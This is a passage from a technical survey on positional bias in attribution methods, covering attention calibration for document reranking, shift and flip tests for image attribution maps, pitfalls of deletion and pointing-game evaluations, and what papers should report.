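A similar test for token positions in an encoder such as BERT is to shuffle the tokens but move each token's position vector along with it. Because the encoder has no causal mask, the output at [CLS] stays the same apart from rounding, so each token should keep its attribution. This test catches indexing errors and methods that treat neighbours in the array as a group. It can't catch a method that favours the position vector for index 0, because that vector moves with its token.

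### Subtracting the positional part of attention

Some researchers measure the positional part of attention and subtract it, a method called attention calibration. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) described an early version in *Found in the Middle*, which examines why language models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt. They gave Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer.

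Documents at the beginning and end got the most attention, even after the team shuffled them at random, so their content wasn't the reason. But the tenth document got clearly more attention when it contained the answer than when it was a random one. Attention therefore depended on both position and relevance. Hsieh and colleagues modelled this as a sum:

attention(document, k) = relevance(document) + bias(k) + noise

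One way to estimate positional bias is to put the same dummy document at each position and measure the attention it gets. Subtracting this value from a real document's attention at the same position removes the bias and leaves the document's relevance, apart from noise and a constant. Suppose the first document gets 9 units of attention and the tenth gets 5, while the dummy gets 8 and 2 in those positions. The first document has the higher raw value, but after subtraction the values are 1 and 3, so the tenth ranks higher.

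The sum is only an approximation. If it were exact, whichever of two positions gets more attention with one document would also get more with any other document. This held in 83 percent of cases. Similarly, whichever of two documents gets more attention at one position would also get more at any other position, which held in 72 percent of cases. Chance would be about 50 percent for both.

It still ranked documents well, as measured by how often the document with the answer was among the top three when that document was in the middle of the prompt.

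| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 30% | 15% |
| Raw attention | 36% | 21% |
| Likelihood of the question given the document | 69% | 58% |
| Calibrated attention | 74% | 68% |

An analyst reading only the raw attention would have concluded that the model hardly noticed the right document. In a second experiment, Hsieh and colleagues changed the attention weights while the model was answering, so that each document's share depended on its calibrated relevance. When the answer was in the middle of the prompt, this improved performance by 6 to 15 percentage points across two sets of questions and two models. This is good evidence that the positional bias affected the model's output and wasn't just a problem with reading attention maps. They did not find the cause of the bias, and they note that a preference for the beginning and end of the prompt may be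 useful in some tasks.

The dummy document requires an extra run of the model for each position. Later methods that rank documents by attention usually need only one extra run, in which "N/A" replaces the question. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, tested how much positional bias this removes. They put the documents in five orders and measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of document pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

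On a set of scientific claims, calibration raised τ from 0.25–0.29 to 0.43–0.49 across the three models tested. For Gemma 3 4B, this means about 74 percent of pairs kept their order, up from 64 percent before calibration. A method without positional bias would keep all of them and a random one would keep half, so much of the bias remained after calibration.

It can also remove the signal, because when the prompt includes an instruction, the run with "N/A" still contains that instruction. The table shows nDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1, for two kinds of task. InstructIR gives each question its own long description of a user and their needs, while ExcluIR uses one short instruction for all questions.

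| Task and model | No calibration | "N/A" with instruction | "N/A" without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructIR, Gemma 3 4B | 0.578 | 0.275 | 0.825 |
| InstructIR, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.677 | 0.228 | 0.810 |
| ExcluIR, Qwen3 4B | 0.717 | 0.809 | 0.293 |
| ExcluIR, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.845 | 0.509 |

The user descriptions in InstructIR already direct attention to the right documents, so a baseline that includes them subtracts the effect of relevance along with that of position. In ExcluIR, the shared instruction seems to attract attention for reasons unrelated to relevance, so it belongs in the baseline. Karypis and colleagues mix the two baselines, using a weight chosen on a small set of examples. For attribution in general, a baseline should contain everything irrelevant to the question and nothing relevant to it. No single blank input does this for every prompt.

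Calibration also helps with images. In *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026), a vision-language model had to find the right one of four images. The image with the most attention was the right one in 42.4 percent of cases. Correcting for a fixed preference for certain positions raised this to 64.4 percent, and a further correction of the model's answers raised it to 71.1 percent.

Two papers describe ways to change the attention inside models that turn a document into a single vector. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) divides the text into blocks of, for example, 128 tokens and gives every block the same total attention from the first token, whose vector represents the document, while keeping the proportions within each block. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) adds a setting for the strength of the correction. It reports better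 retrieval of information from later parts of a passage and almost no change in ordinary search, where one model's nDCG was 62.4 (out of 100) without calibration and 62.2 to 62.4 with three versions of the calibration.

Giving every block equal attention is a design choice, and it would misrepresent a text whose main point is in the first paragraph. Subtracting a baseline from the attribution map afterwards leaves the model unchanged, but changing the attention weights produces a different model, and an attribution for that model doesn't explain the original model's answers.

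### Shifting and flipping images

If a picture moves two patches to the right and the model's prediction stays the same, the attribution map should move two patches to the right as well. Researchers call this equivariance:

Φ(τ(x)) = τ(Φ(x))

Here x is the image, τ is the shift or flip, and Φ(x) is the attribution map. Suppose a network divides images of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, which gives columns 0 to 13. If the map highlights a dog in column 3, the highlight should move to column 5 when the image is shifted 32 pixels to the right, or to column 10 when it is flipped horizontally. A highlight that stays in column 3 reflects the position rather than the dog.

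Shifting the image by whole patches is the best first test. A shift of 20 pixels also changes where the patch borders cut through the dog, so the map may change for reasons unrelated to position. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) combined a 20-pixel horizontal shift with an 8-pixel vertical shift and a rotation of 5 degrees. Two existing attribution methods, AttnLRP and LeGrad, highlighted different parts of the object before and after these changes, though one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

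The paper's own method computes the attribution for about 50 slightly transformed copies of an image, reverses each transformation and averages the results. Patterns that follow the object reinforce each other, while patterns fixed to the patch grid blur. This is a reasonable remedy, but the shift test is less informative for the new method because the averaging largely guarantees that it passes.

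The test works only if the prediction stays the same, so *COSE* (2023) compares maps separately for images whose predicted class changes. In one example, a model correctly classifies the original picture as a flamingo but classifies it as an ibis after a transformation, and the map changes too, as a good map should. Flips are also unsuitable for tasks in which left and right matter, such as reading text.

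The method's baseline can also cause a failure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) found that methods such as integrated gradients are reliably equivariant only if the transformation leaves their baseline unchanged. A shift leaves a plain grey image unchanged but alters a fixed pattern of noise.

Adding a little noise to the image is a weaker test, because a map that ignores the image will pass it. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. On the standard vision transformer, attention rollout changed less under small disturbances than any other method, but its maps were nearly flat. A perfectly flat map would also pass the shift test, so a stability test needs to be paired with an accuracy test.

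A common test of attribution maps is the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map falls inside a box around the object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image, which matters because the objects in test photographs are often large and central. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, a random point fell inside the box 61 percent of the time, so attention rollout's score of 64 percent was hardly better than chance.

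Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's features with their gradients, had perfect scores on three of the networks. When the team used exact outlines instead of boxes, only 51 to 60 percent of Grad-CAM's total attribution on these networks was on the object, compared with 18 percent for a random map. Grad-CAM found the objects, but the boxes greatly overstated its precision.

### When the tests mislead

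Deletion has a positional bias of its own, because it shifts all later tokens to earlier positions. If a model is sensitive to absolute positions, its output will therefore change more when words near the start are deleted, whatever the words are. Replacing a word with another of the same token length avoids this shift.

Replacing a cue can make the text unnatural. "A table film" is unlike anything in a set of reviews, so the score may change because the sentence is odd rather than because the cue is missing. Using several replacements for each cue helps, as does replacing an ordinary word at the same position for comparison.

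The first token needs extra care because changing it can disturb the attention sink in a model without a BOS token. One solution is to start every sentence with the same short phrase and test only the positions after it. In the "superb" example, the cues might then be at indices 4 to 23, and an uneven result could no longer come from changes to the sink at index 0. However, this test couldn't detect a bias towards index 0 itself.

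Adding a supposedly neutral prefix or reordering sentences may change a text's meaning as well as its token positions. An opening sentence about the weather can change the topic, and a sentence that starts with "However" reads differently at the beginning. Trying several prefixes gives a better idea of how much the wording matters.

The model and method may treat inputs without signal differently from normal text, because such inputs are unusual. The result expected by chance is also not always obvious. Kamp and colleagues, whose random strings are described earlier, found it by simulation. They had ten simulated models pick positions at random for 1,000 strings each, calculated how much the models disagreed, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real models disagreed more than the simulated ones for every combination of model, method and dataset, so sampling noise alone did not explain their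 uneven preferences.

Finally, if the real signals cluster at certain positions, accurate attributions will be unevenly distributed too. If "superb" were at index 0 in 240 of the 1,000 sentences, an accurate method would rank that position first 240 times. In natural text, one can estimate the expected distribution by marking the decisive words by hand or by measuring the effect of replacing each word. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes the same problem in predicting where people look in pictures. People look at the centre more often, so a score that penalises every preference for the centre can rank an accurate model too low. Another score measures how much better a model predicts gaze than a centre-only baseline does. For attribution, comparing against a similar position-only baseline is usually safer than assuming that all positions are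 equally likely to matter.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a choice of position only if they know which token it selected and what the alternatives were. A paper should therefore report:

- the index, whether it counts special tokens, and which tokens it selected in what share of the inputs
- the settings for BOS, padding and the chat template
- the layer, and whether the analysis used the hidden state before or after normalisation
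- how many positions and layers the researchers tried, and whether they chose between them on separate data
- the results at the other positions, or at least a plot of the average attribution at each position
- the score of a baseline that knows only the position, next to the score of the method
- the results of moving the content and replacing the credited tokens, with the number of inputs and the uncertainty

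In their study of language models and brain activity, Proietti and colleagues plotted how far the words with the highest attribution were from the end of the context for every model. For two models, they also showed separate plots for each of the eight participants, so readers can check whether the average hides large differences between them. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* lists its use of a single attribution method as a limitation, which is also worth stating.

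A short paragraph can cover most of this, as in this example for an invented study: "We used the hidden state after layer 16 at the last token before padding. This token was a full stop in 97 percent of the 2,000 texts. We chose this position from 12 candidates using 500 other texts, on which accuracy was 81 percent at the full stop and 84 percent at the last word of the claim. A classifier given only the length of the text and the position of the claim reached 58 percent. Replacing the decisive word changed the prediction in 71 percent of the texts, and this share was between 68 and 73 percent wherever the word appeared."
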